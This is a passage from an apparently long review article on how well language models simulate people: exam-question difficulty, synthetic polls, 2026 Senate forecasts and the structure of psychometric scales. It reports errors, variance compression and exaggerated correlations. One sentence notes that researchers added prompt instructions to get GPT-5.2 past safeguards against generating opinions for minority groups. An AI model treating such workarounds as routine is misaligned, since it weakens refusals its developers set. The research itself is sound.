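The memory limit was much worse at showing which questions were hard. For the six models, the correlation with real difficulty was between 0.22 and 0.38, whereas the correlation between the difficulties measured in two halves of the pupils was 0.90. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because a true-or-false question is easier to guess than one with several boxes to tick. A second version, in which the model saw the question first and kept two relevant facts, reached a correlation of up to 0.46, but the model still scored above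 90% on the questions.

The simplest remedy is to use a weaker model. Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were worse at mathematics often simulated classes better, and the best examinees in Xiong and colleagues' study included the modest Mistral Small 3.1. But a model can be too weak. Llama 2 7B answered only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, so many of its errors were probably closer to guesses than to students' mistakes. A weak model also cannot simulate strong students, whom a board needs as well as weak ones.

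### Does progress make the problem worse?

More capable models are mostly worse at role-playing students. Gemini 3.7 Flash was even less like the Norwegian pupils than the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Benedetto and colleagues in which GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at raising its accuracy when the prompt asked for a more able student.

By contrast, newer models have tended to be better at judging difficulty. On the medical licensing exam, the correlations in Li and colleagues' study rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5. In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues reported 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same 667 questions, although with so few questions the gain over GPT-5 could be chance. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.35 on the other 466, where the older Gemma 3 27B had reached 0.08. The trend does not hold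 for SAT mathematics, where GPT-5 did worse than even GPT-3.5.

More capable models also did better with skill profiles, as noted in the previous section. To predict that a student will answer 4 to 2(*x* + 4) = 12, a model must follow the wrong procedure accurately, and a stronger model can do that more reliably.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 as a struggling student. GPT-5.4 already scored 97% on the Norwegian reading questions, so newer models have little room to be less realistic in that role. A more useful test would give the newest models detailed skill profiles and unpublished questions, then compare the mistakes they predict with those real students make.

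## How close do synthetic surveys come to surveys of people?

In an opinion survey, a model only has to choose each answer about as often as people do, whereas in an exam a capable model has to hide what it knows. Argyle and colleagues' early results with GPT-3 suggested that a model could match people's survey answers in this way. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the sceptical research that soon followed, including a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues.

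### Good averages, wrong relationships

Bisbee and colleagues wrote a persona for each of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020, with traits such as age, race, income, party and ideology. In 2023, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as each persona and rate 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They repeated this 30 times per persona.

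GPT-3.5's average ratings ranked the groups in much the same order as people's did, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average. But that standard is lenient. People's ratings had a standard deviation of very roughly 20 points, so a synthetic average could be 15 points off and still meet it.

The errors were larger among Democrats and Republicans separately. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. The synthetic ratings also varied too little, which is called variance compression. Together, these errors would mislead anyone who used the model to plan a survey. Based on GPT-3.5's figures, a researcher would need only 33 people for a 99% chance of detecting that partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. Applying the usual formula to the human figures gives about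 300.

Political scientists often care less about average opinions than about how opinions vary with age, income or education. They estimate this with a regression, which gives each trait a coefficient for how much the answer changes with that trait when the others stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues found that 48% of the coefficients estimated from synthetic answers differed significantly from those estimated from human answers. The sign was wrong in about a third of those cases, so the synthetic data would have suggested, for example, that older people felt warmer towards a group when they felt colder. The synthetic data matched the human data best on ideology and overstated the influence of party, but most of the errors involved other traits.

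Accuracy also depended on which traits the prompt included. A persona with only political traits gave about the same error as the full one, but a persona with only demographic traits was much less accurate in rating parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. A prompt first run in April 2023 gave noticeably less extreme ratings when repeated in July, after OpenAI had updated the model.

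### Pew's digital twins

These problems may not be limited to GPT-3.5. In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of whether AI-generated data could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. Smith and five co-authors used digital twins instead of bare demographic personas, but still concluded that synthetic surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood". The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and the results changed with the AI model.

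Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents typically exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Both distortions would arise if a model gave each twin the answer most likely for someone like them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. Such a model would produce figures of 100% and 0%, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans supported it, the results would show 100% support in both parties. Real models are less extreme, but any tendency to favour the most likely answer pushes the results in these directions.

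Pew runs a large panel of its own and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion, so it was unlikely to favor synthetic surveys. Its president, Michael Dimock, later wrote in *The Hill* that they "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion" (quoted in Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year*, 2026). He listed the growing number of such surveys among the reasons the 2026 midterm elections were confusing to follow.

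### Familiar questions and new ones

The American company Verasight has a more direct interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of people and benefits if synthetic surveys look bad. Vendors of synthetic samples have the opposite interest. Verasight's reports are still useful because they give errors for particular questions. The error is the average difference between the synthetic and human percentages across the answer options. If people split 60–40 and the synthetic answers split 55–45, the error is 5 points.

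Verasight's first test, in 2025, used personas for 1,500 real respondents. According to Morris and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was off by about four points on approval of President Trump, but by roughly 15 points on average among Hispanic and Black respondents and by up to 30 in small subgroups. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the model put the wrong side ahead. It also gave almost no "don't know" answers. Morris judged the overall errors "too large to tolerate in academic, political, and most market-research contexts", according to the news site Futurism.

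Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* switched to GPT-5, told it to reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and real opinion on tariffs. These changes improved the estimate of the midterm vote, worsened the estimate of Trump's approval, and left the estimate for an immigration question far off. A third report, on brand awareness and product testing, found larger errors than in the political tests.

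The fourth test covered many more topics. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then asked 2,000 American adults those questions. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared their answers with GPT-5.2's answers for matching personas. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get the model past its safeguards against generating opinions for minority groups.

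Across 52 questions with 305 answer options, GPT-5.2's average error was 14.5 points. It was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The answers to each question add up to 100%, so on average only about 17% of people chose each option. Predicting 0% for every option would therefore have given an average error of about 17 points, not much more than GPT-5.2's.

Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of that average because the model did so badly on them. It usually picked only one or two answers, and it never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked.

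In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 political questions. Finally, the researchers weighted the synthetic sample to match the census and the political attitudes in the real interviews.

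The average error was 6.6 points. On Trump's approval and on the generic ballot, which asks which party people would support for Congress, the error was close to what chance alone would produce in a new poll of 1,000 people. The table shows errors from this test and from the fourth report.

| Question | Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ballot | GPT-5.4 | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | GPT-5.4 | 2.1 |
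| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | GPT-5.2 | 2.5 |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | GPT-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | GPT-5.2 | 3.8 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | GPT-5.4 | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | GPT-5.4 | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | GPT-5.4 | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | GPT-5.4 | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | GPT-5.4 | 12.8 |
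| Trends in customer service | GPT-5.2 | 27 |
| Experience of inadequate medical care | GPT-5.2 | 30 |
| Do employers respect online degrees? | GPT-5.2 | 33 |

Morris and colleagues attribute the low errors to how well political identity predicts the answers. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which models can learn from. By contrast, the American operation in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended, and a person's party does little to predict whether a doctor has ever treated them badly.

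The theme park question helps to separate these explanations. "Trump Land" does not exist, so the model probably had few or no polls about it to learn from, but a person's vote is a good guide to their interest in going. This suggests that a synthetic survey can handle a new question if it divides people along familiar lines. But GPT-5.4 missed by 9.2 points on deportation, which is among the most discussed and most partisan issues in American politics, so a synthetic survey can still be badly wrong on a partisan question.

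The good results also depended on the 15,000 interviews with people, which would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 to collect. The interviews supplied both the political attitudes in the personas and the totals used for weighting. Once a synthetic sample has the right mix of Democrats and Republicans, its generic ballot result almost follows from that mix. Morris and colleagues also measured the errors against percentages from these interviews.

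They attribute 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error to the predicted attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to GPT-5.4. This subtraction is too simple, because they measured the 3.6 points on party, ideology and the other predicted traits, not on the 16 survey questions. Errors from the two sources can also cancel or reinforce each other.

Having the model reason step by step about each persona lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, more than any other change. Asking the model directly for the national percentages and then moving the personas' answers halfway towards them also helped, especially on questions about recent events. With this second method, the survey is partly a forecast by the model, and the personas mainly fill in the detail.

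### The 2026 midterms

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, liked Pew's report but asked which of its two samples was right. Surveys of human panels also contain errors, so the model is not always wrong when its results differ from a panel's. Elections help answer this question because officials eventually count the votes. Elections also allow tests on results that no model can have seen.

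Five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, Morris, Leff and Enns finalized synthetic forecasts for 14 Senate races. They drew 1,000 personas for each state from a population matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimated how each persona would vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day and with preliminary election results.

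| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error in the margin is about twice the error in either party's share of the two-party vote. If the true result is 52–48 and the forecast is 50–50, each share is off by 2 points and the margin by 4. The 8.3-point error in the margin is therefore equivalent to an error of about 4 points in a candidate's share, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6.6 points in the June test.

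Most of the gap between the methods comes from the lean towards Republicans. Typical error here is the root mean square, so the squared lean can be subtracted from the squared error. This leaves 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 points for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). The model was nearly as good as the polls at predicting which races would go better or worse for each party. But nobody could have subtracted the lean before the votes were counted, and with only 14 races, a few unusual results could change the comparison.

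The polls did not do especially well either. Someone with no state polls and a small budget might reasonably have accepted the synthetic forecasts. But those forecasts still depended on polling, because the balance between the parties in the personas came from Pew's surveys of people.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic poll of the House elections that greatly overstated the Democratic lead. Its personas had life stories, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read, and they answered in stages modelled on how psychologists think people answer survey questions. They favoured Democrats more than personas with only demographic traits did. This was the direction that polls suggested, but the personas gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

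If the House polls understated Democratic support as the Senate polls did, the true error was smaller than ten points. Even so, the two projects' results differed from the polls in opposite directions, so a pollster cannot assume that language models favour one party and correct for it. Personas that received news gave Democrats a larger lead than those that did not, though Jonaitis and colleagues consider that difference very uncertain.

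### Do models exaggerate differences between groups or shrink them?

A model can estimate overall support accurately and still be wrong about particular groups. This matters to campaigns, which usually want more than the overall percentage and may want to know how young women or independents differ from other voters. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, but the model estimates 76% and 22%. If the two parties are equally large, the model's overall figure is 49%, close to the true 50%, even though its estimates for the parties are off by 14 and 12 percentage points.

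Similarly, in the June test, GPT-5.4's average error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, compared with 6.6 overall. In each of these groups, its estimates were too close to an even split. Errors by education level were smaller, at 7.6 to 9.6 points. In a poll of people, estimates for the parties would usually be more precise than those for small demographic groups, because the poll includes more people from each party.

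In the Senate test, GPT-6 Sol also made the differences smaller than they were in a large poll of voters. It got the direction of most of them right, with a correlation of 0.79. It did worst among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also failed with independents.

Pew, Bisbee and colleagues, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng all found the opposite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions from two large surveys, and measured how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks in the real data, but explained up to about 67% in the models' answers.

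Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes/no question. If the trait that separates them explains 1.5% of the variation in answers, about 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes. If it explains 67%, the figures are 91% and 9%. A bank that believed the second result might run separate campaigns for liberals and conservatives, even though the two groups feel much the same about it.

Chen and colleagues studied how such exaggeration would affect a company choosing which group of customers to target. The models made the differences between groups two to four times too large. A company relying on them would have targeted the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, the models showed a difference between groups that did not exist among real people. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as Llama 3.1 8B.

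The answer format may explain part of the disagreement. The June test asked for probabilities, so a model could give a typical Republican a 20% chance of disagreeing with most of the party. A model that has to choose one answer may give the typical one every time. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues tried both formats and found exaggeration across their tests. Verasight's personas also combined traits that separate statistical models predicted, so some may have been odd mixtures, such as a conservative who reads liberal news and voted for Kamala Harris. Such mixtures would blur the difference between the parties.

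Morris and Leff report another sign of shrinking. When an option was 10 points more popular with people, it was on average only 8.2 points more popular in GPT-5.2's answers. They interpret this as a tendency towards even splits, but the average would also fall if the model's answers sometimes reversed the majority and minority views. For example, if people split 70–30 and the model's answers split 30–70, those answers lower the average even though they are no closer to an even split.

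As long as synthetic surveys can either overstate or understate the differences between groups, depending on the set-up, researchers need human answers from each group before they can correct the results by shrinking or stretching every difference.

### A lookup table as the competitor

Suppose a synthetic survey predicts 45% of individual answers correctly. Whether that is good depends on how easy those answers were to predict. If 45% of people with a given age, education and party choose "somewhat agree", then predicting that answer for all of them, which requires no AI, is also right 45% of the time.

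Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four language models with a naive demographic baseline, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. Both received the same traits and had to predict the same people's answers. The researchers built the table from people outside the test and trained slightly more sophisticated statistical models on the same data.

The ten American questions came from the 2016 to 2024 waves of the General Social Survey and covered subjects such as happiness, trust and the role of women, with about 100 respondents for each question. The best language models only matched the lookup table, and all the language models did worse than the best statistical model. On 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

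The baseline still outperformed the models when Chen and colleagues used scoring methods less strict than exact matching, which counts an answer of 7 instead of 8 on a ten-point scale as wrong. They gave partial credit for near misses, and they also scored the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer.

They conclude that a model playing an individual adds nothing to what the demographic traits already imply. That conclusion is fair for a company that has a large human survey with the same question, and such a company should use the survey. It is too strong for a company with a new question, because a lookup table, unlike a language model, needs thousands of people's answers to that question. The best models matched the table on the American questions without being given those answers, which is a respectable result, although they may have learned from published results of the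 same survey.

One explanation for the international result is that a lookup table can record the typical answers in each country from about 1,450 respondents, while a language model depends on whatever its training data contained about that country. Bang and colleagues found that every model did better on polls from the United States and Western Europe, which fits this explanation. Synthetic surveys are thus least reliable where surveys of people are scarce and a substitute would be most useful.

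The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well in both surveys, so someone who checked only the national percentages might have approved them without noticing the errors about individuals and groups. Chen and colleagues tested only personas made of demographic and political traits, so their results don't show how much predictions about individuals could improve with richer information.

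### What a 90% match can mean

Market researchers often don't need accurate percentages. A company with ten ideas for a new toothpaste may only want to know which two to develop. In a 2025 study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, synthetic consumers rated how likely they were to buy various personal care products. Their ratings reached 90% of human test–retest reliability, one of the most favourable results for synthetic surveys.

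The 90% figure measures how closely synthetic ratings agree with human ones about which products are more appealing, as a share of how closely two groups of people agree with each other. It is not the share of answers that were correct. Two groups rating the same products don't agree perfectly, so their agreement sets a practical limit on how well any substitute can do. If two human groups' ratings correlate at 0.80, for example, synthetic ratings that reach 90% of that limit correlate with human ones at 0.72. Using this limit is sensible because it doesn't count noise in human answers as the model's error.

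Synthetic consumers can rank products correctly but still get the ratings wrong, as with the difficulty of exam questions. Suppose people give three toothpastes average ratings of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.5 out of 5, and synthetic consumers give them 3.3, 3.5 and 3.8. The order is the same, but the synthetic ratings don't show that people dislike the first toothpaste and love the third. In the study itself, the synthetic answers varied too little to show how many people would buy a product.

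The result is therefore compatible with Verasight's poor results for product testing, which concerned percentages. A synthetic ranking could help a company shorten a list of ideas before testing the best ones on people, but a company deciding how much toothpaste to manufacture needs the percentage of people who would buy it.

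## Do synthetic answers hang together as human answers do?

Researchers can check synthetic answers to a single survey question by comparing the percentages with those from human respondents. But psychologists usually measure a construct such as work engagement with a scale of many items, and they rely on how each person's answers to those items relate to one another.

Suppose 1,000 employees answer 17 questions about their engagement, and someone then shuffles each column of the spreadsheet separately. Every question keeps the same average and percentages, but each row now mixes answers from different employees. A row may describe someone who is bursting with energy at work but dreads going there.

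### What a scale needs besides correct averages

If a scale measures one construct, such as work engagement, its items should correlate, because a person's engagement influences all of her answers. Many scales have subscales, such as energy and absorption for engagement, and items should correlate more strongly within a subscale than across subscales. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which estimates how many unobserved attributes, called factors, would explain the correlations among items. Scores should also relate to other measures as theory predicts. For example, more engaged employees should report better performance.

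Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's reliability, summarises how well the items agree. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are interchangeable. For *k* items that vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If people's answers to six items have an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 1.8/2.5, or 0.72. If a model's answers to the same items have an average correlation of 0.6, alpha is 3.6/4, or 0.90. The model's answers then look more reliable, even though they are worse data.

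This could mislead someone designing a scale. Reaching an alpha of 0.80 takes ten items if the average correlation between items is 0.3, but only three if it is 0.6. A designer who saw a correlation of 0.6 in a pilot with synthetic respondents might cut the scale to three items, and alpha would fall to 0.56 if the correlation among people was 0.3.

### 263 Lithuanian employees and 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested all of these properties in their August 2026 audit. They used a survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in spring 2020. Its 68 items form 12 subscales and cover attitudes to organisational change, engagement with change, work engagement and job performance. 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the survey as 100 of these employees. Each prompt contained a short profile of the employee, including their age, role, sector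 and how relevant recent changes at work were to them, followed by all 68 items in Lithuanian.

The audit's similarity score combines five comparisons with the answers of all 263 employees, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares the best model, MiniMax M3, with a statistical baseline and the real answers of the same 100 people.

| What the score compares | Weight | MiniMax M3 | Statistical baseline | Same people's real answers |
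|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each answer occurs | 25% | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pattern of correlations between items | 25% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cronbach's alpha of the attitudes scale | 20% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Link from attitudes to performance through engagement | 20% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Differences between groups | 10% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Total | | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The baseline is a Gaussian copula, a formula that generates new rows of answers with the same answer frequencies and much the same correlations as a set of real ones. It involves no language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees whom the models were not imitating. Like the lookup table in the previous section, it needs other people's answers to the same questions, so a researcher with a completely new scale could not use it.

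MiniMax M3 matched the baseline mainly because of the fourth row, which is the least reliable. Even the 100 people's real answers scored only 0.71 there. The effect in the whole sample was only 0.16, and the effect in these people's answers differed from it by about 0.15. Without this row, the best model is MiniMax M2.7 with 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the baseline and 0.93 for the real answers.

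The total of 0.89 for real answers is also somewhat inflated, because those 100 people are among the 263 who set the benchmark. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same two researchers, used the 100 people alone as the benchmark. Against that benchmark, other groups of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, and eight models scored higher, up to 0.84. With samples this small, the total score cannot distinguish the best models from real people.

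Other tests can tell the models' answers from human ones. In the follow-up, the other groups of employees scored 0.99 on how often each answer occurs, and no model scored above 0.90. In the audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained simple classifiers to tell real questionnaires from synthetic ones. Given a real questionnaire and one from the median model, the classifiers would pick out the synthetic one about 99% of the time. They could not tell a copula's questionnaires from real ones.

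### Narrow answers and blurred subscales

One sign that answers are synthetic is that they vary less than human answers. The spread of the median model's answers across employees was 55% of the human spread on performance items and 47% on work engagement items. The models also varied their answers less within a questionnaire. People chose an endpoint of the scale 27% of the time, compared with about 5% for the models.

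A model can match the average human answer without matching how much people's answers vary. When 30 of the employees rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. GPT-5.4 mini answered 560 times on behalf of these people and chose 2 in 552 cases. Its average was 1.99, close to the human average of 2.07.

The synthetic answers were also too consistent with one another, as in the six-item example but to a lesser degree. *Probable but Not Valid* covers 47 text-generating models, including most of the original 37. In the median model's answers, the average correlation between two items was 0.36, compared with 0.22 among the 263 employees. The median alpha of the subscales was 0.88, compared with 0.81 in people.

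Strong correlations across the whole questionnaire make its subscales hard to tell apart. Psychologists usually treat two subscales as indistinct if items from different subscales correlate almost as strongly as items from the same one (a ratio above 0.85). In the audit, a third of subscale pairs were indistinct by this standard in the human data, compared with two-thirds in the average model's data.

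Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared factor structures using Tucker's φ, which measures how similar the links between items and factors are in two datasets. A value of 1 means that the pattern is the same. For work engagement, the models averaged 0.86, just above the 0.85 that psychologists usually require for a fair match. But the calculation pairs the factors favourably, which inflates φ. It was still 0.76 when the researchers randomly swapped the item labels. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

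The result was more convincing for the performance scale. The models averaged 0.83, compared with 0.37 for shuffled labels, so they reproduced which performance items belong together. Only 16 of the 37 models beat chance on attitudes to change.

### Links that people do not show

Many psychological studies examine mediation, in which one thing influences another through a third. The original Lithuanian study proposed that employees with a more positive attitude to change are more engaged, and that engaged employees perform better. The link from attitudes to engagement was 0.42, and the link from engagement to performance was 0.39. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance is the product of the two, 0.16.

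Of the 37 models, 36 showed an effect in the same direction as the human one, but the median effect was 0.42, more than two and a half times as large. As with GPT-3.5's ratings in the previous section, a researcher who used that figure to plan a study would recruit too few people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other paths for which the employees' answers showed no clear indirect effect. The models' combined answers showed an effect for four of them. For example, the indirect effect of dedication to work on task performance, through the attitude subscale on behavior, was 0.04 in people and 0.13 in the models. When each model was analyzed separately, the median model produced two such false effects and GPT-5.4 mini produced six.

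"False" is slightly too strong, because a survey of 263 people can miss a small effect, and the test doesn't show whether the synthetic effect differs significantly from the human one. But in the follow-up, answers from a copula fitted to the same employees produced none of the seven effects. Searching synthetic answers for new causal paths therefore risks finding some that exist only in the model.

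Regressions fitted to synthetic data also predicted human outcomes poorly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used attitudes and engagement to predict the performance of real employees. Their regression explained 28% of the variation in performance (*R*² = 0.28) when it was fitted to data from other employees. Its average *R*² fell to −0.14 when it was fitted to synthetic respondents, which is worse than predicting the average performance for everyone.

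Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did as well as the human data, while 20 had a negative *R*². MiniMax M3, which had the best overall score, had an *R*² of only −0.24. GPT-5.4 mini did worst, at −1.79. In its answers, attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.37 in people, so the regression gave attitudes far too much weight.

### Five dimensions instead of ten

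The Lithuanian results come from one small sample, but synthetic opinion surveys show the same excess consistency. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

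Suchecki and Florès measured how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain. Their measure, the participation ratio, is 15 if answers to different questions are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

For 15 questions, the ratio equals 15/(1 + 14*r*²), where *r*² is the average squared correlation between two questions. Solving for *r* gives a typical correlation of about 0.20 in people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

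Some of the gap may come from noise in people's answers, since a misread question or a passing mood weakens correlations. If noise made up 30% of the variation in each human answer, people's answers would have about seven dimensions without it, which is still more than either model's had.

Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, including all three about trust in others. Both models' answers varied less than people's on interest in politics, where Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80% of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people. Checking whether synthetic answers vary enough therefore can't replace checking how they correlate.

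### When the model has read an interview

In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues interviewed staff at after-school programmes in the southeastern United States. They gave the transcripts of 19 interviews to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in early 2025. The staff had also completed a 15-item questionnaire about their reasons for exercising, and the models filled in the same questionnaire for each person.

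The models' average for each item broadly followed the human one, but low averages were too low and high averages too high. The synthetic answers varied much less from person to person than the real ones did. Interviews increased the variation for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and improved the match with people's answers more than age, sex and race did. The largest errors were on items with negative emotional words, such as one about feeling ashamed after missing a session.

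Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models followed individual items but had difficulty reproducing the structure of the whole scale. They base this on a weighted total that adds scores for motives such as enjoyment and subtracts scores for motives such as guilt or pressure from others. Adding personal information brought only Claude's total closer to the human one.

That is weak evidence about structure. Zhang and colleagues did not run a factor analysis, and 19 people would have been too few for one. The total can also be wrong when the structure is right. The models scored the subtracted items too low and the added items too high, and both errors raise the total. The weights of the four subscales add up to six, so a half-point error on each subscale becomes a three-point error in the total.

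### Why are the answers too consistent?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize two causes. A model may reduce a detailed persona to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer every item to fit it. It may also choose a point on the scale early in the questionnaire and reuse it for similarly worded items.

The second cause cannot be the whole explanation, because Suchecki and Florès put each question in a separate prompt and their models' answers were still too strongly correlated. The narrow spread of answers is not enough to explain these correlations either. If every answer to an item moved halfway towards that item's average, the spread would halve but the correlations would stay the same.

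The European data fit the idea of a general impression better. The facts in the persona predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini also relied on the same few values for many questions. For eight of the 15 questions, one of the three strongest predictors of its answers was how much the person valued "understanding different people". Answers influenced by the same value will tend to correlate.

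Suchecki and Florès tested whether the model used these cues. When they removed the three strongest predictors for each question from 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas, the personas explained about half as much of the variation in answers.

The models in the Lithuanian audit similarly exaggerated the link between two answers. Employees who considered recent changes at work relevant to them were slightly less likely to say they disliked change, with a correlation of −0.14. In the models' answers, the average correlation was −0.72.

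*Probable but Not Valid* offers a more basic explanation. Human answers to different items correlate largely because people differ in ways that a short profile does not record. A model given only the profile has to invent these differences and tends to make them too simple.

The follow-up also tested 14 decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Most models' answers to different items correlated about as strongly as people's, with a median of 0.28. But 13 of the 14 separated the subscales less clearly than people did. Reducing the correlations to a human level therefore does not by itself make the subscales as distinct as they are in human answers.

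### Do better prompts, more reasoning or newer models help?

The most direct remedy is to tell the model to answer less uniformly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use the full scale and vary their answers like a real person. The share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 4% to 10%, still far below the human 27%. The match with the human pattern of correlations fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66.

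Including worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) had even less effect. The six models' average similarity score was 0.66 both with and without the complete answers of three real employees in the prompt. Changing the temperature made no difference distinguishable from chance.

Of six models that answered with both minimal and high reasoning effort, three scored higher with high effort and three scored lower, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Suchecki and Florès also cite a 2026 test by Pew Research Center in which synthetic answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

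Across the 37 models, the average score was 0.18 higher with the full profile than with none. But the score did not rise with every addition to the profile. It averaged 0.67 with only sex and age, fell to 0.61 with role and education added, and rose to 0.70 with the full profile.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also averaged all the models' answers for each persona. This removed much of the remaining variation between personas, and the averaged answers scored 0.56, lower than any single model's answers.

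The language of the questionnaire also affects the models' answers. For 30 of the personas, the models answered in both Lithuanian and English, and the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages. Two runs in Lithuanian differed by 0.05 points. A firm that checks its synthetic panel by running it twice in the same language would miss the language effect, which is about five times as large as the difference between runs. Nobody surveyed the employees in English, so the audit cannot show how much their answers would also shift.

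Newer models have not solved the problem so far. *Probable but Not Valid* compares successive releases in ten product lines, with answers collected up to October 2026. In eight lines, the newest release scored lower than the line's latest model in the original audit. The drop was larger than chance would explain in five lines, and no line showed a clear gain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61, compared with 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 models with 0.51.

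All the models in that comparison used minimal reasoning, which may put any newer models built to reason for longer at a disadvantage. The follow-up also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. One possible reason for the decline is that developers train assistants to give moderate answers.

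## Can models predict individuals, or only group averages?

A model can be good at predicting how a group will respond on average but poor at predicting how each person in it will respond. Suppose a charity has drafted two fundraising letters. It needs to know how much more the average supporter would give after reading one than the other to choose between them, but it needs a prediction for each person to decide which supporters to phone.

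Most of the synthetic respondents in the previous section were based on short profiles, so the models had to fill in the other details that make each person different. Digital twins, which Pew also used for its synthetic polls, are meant to supply those details.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

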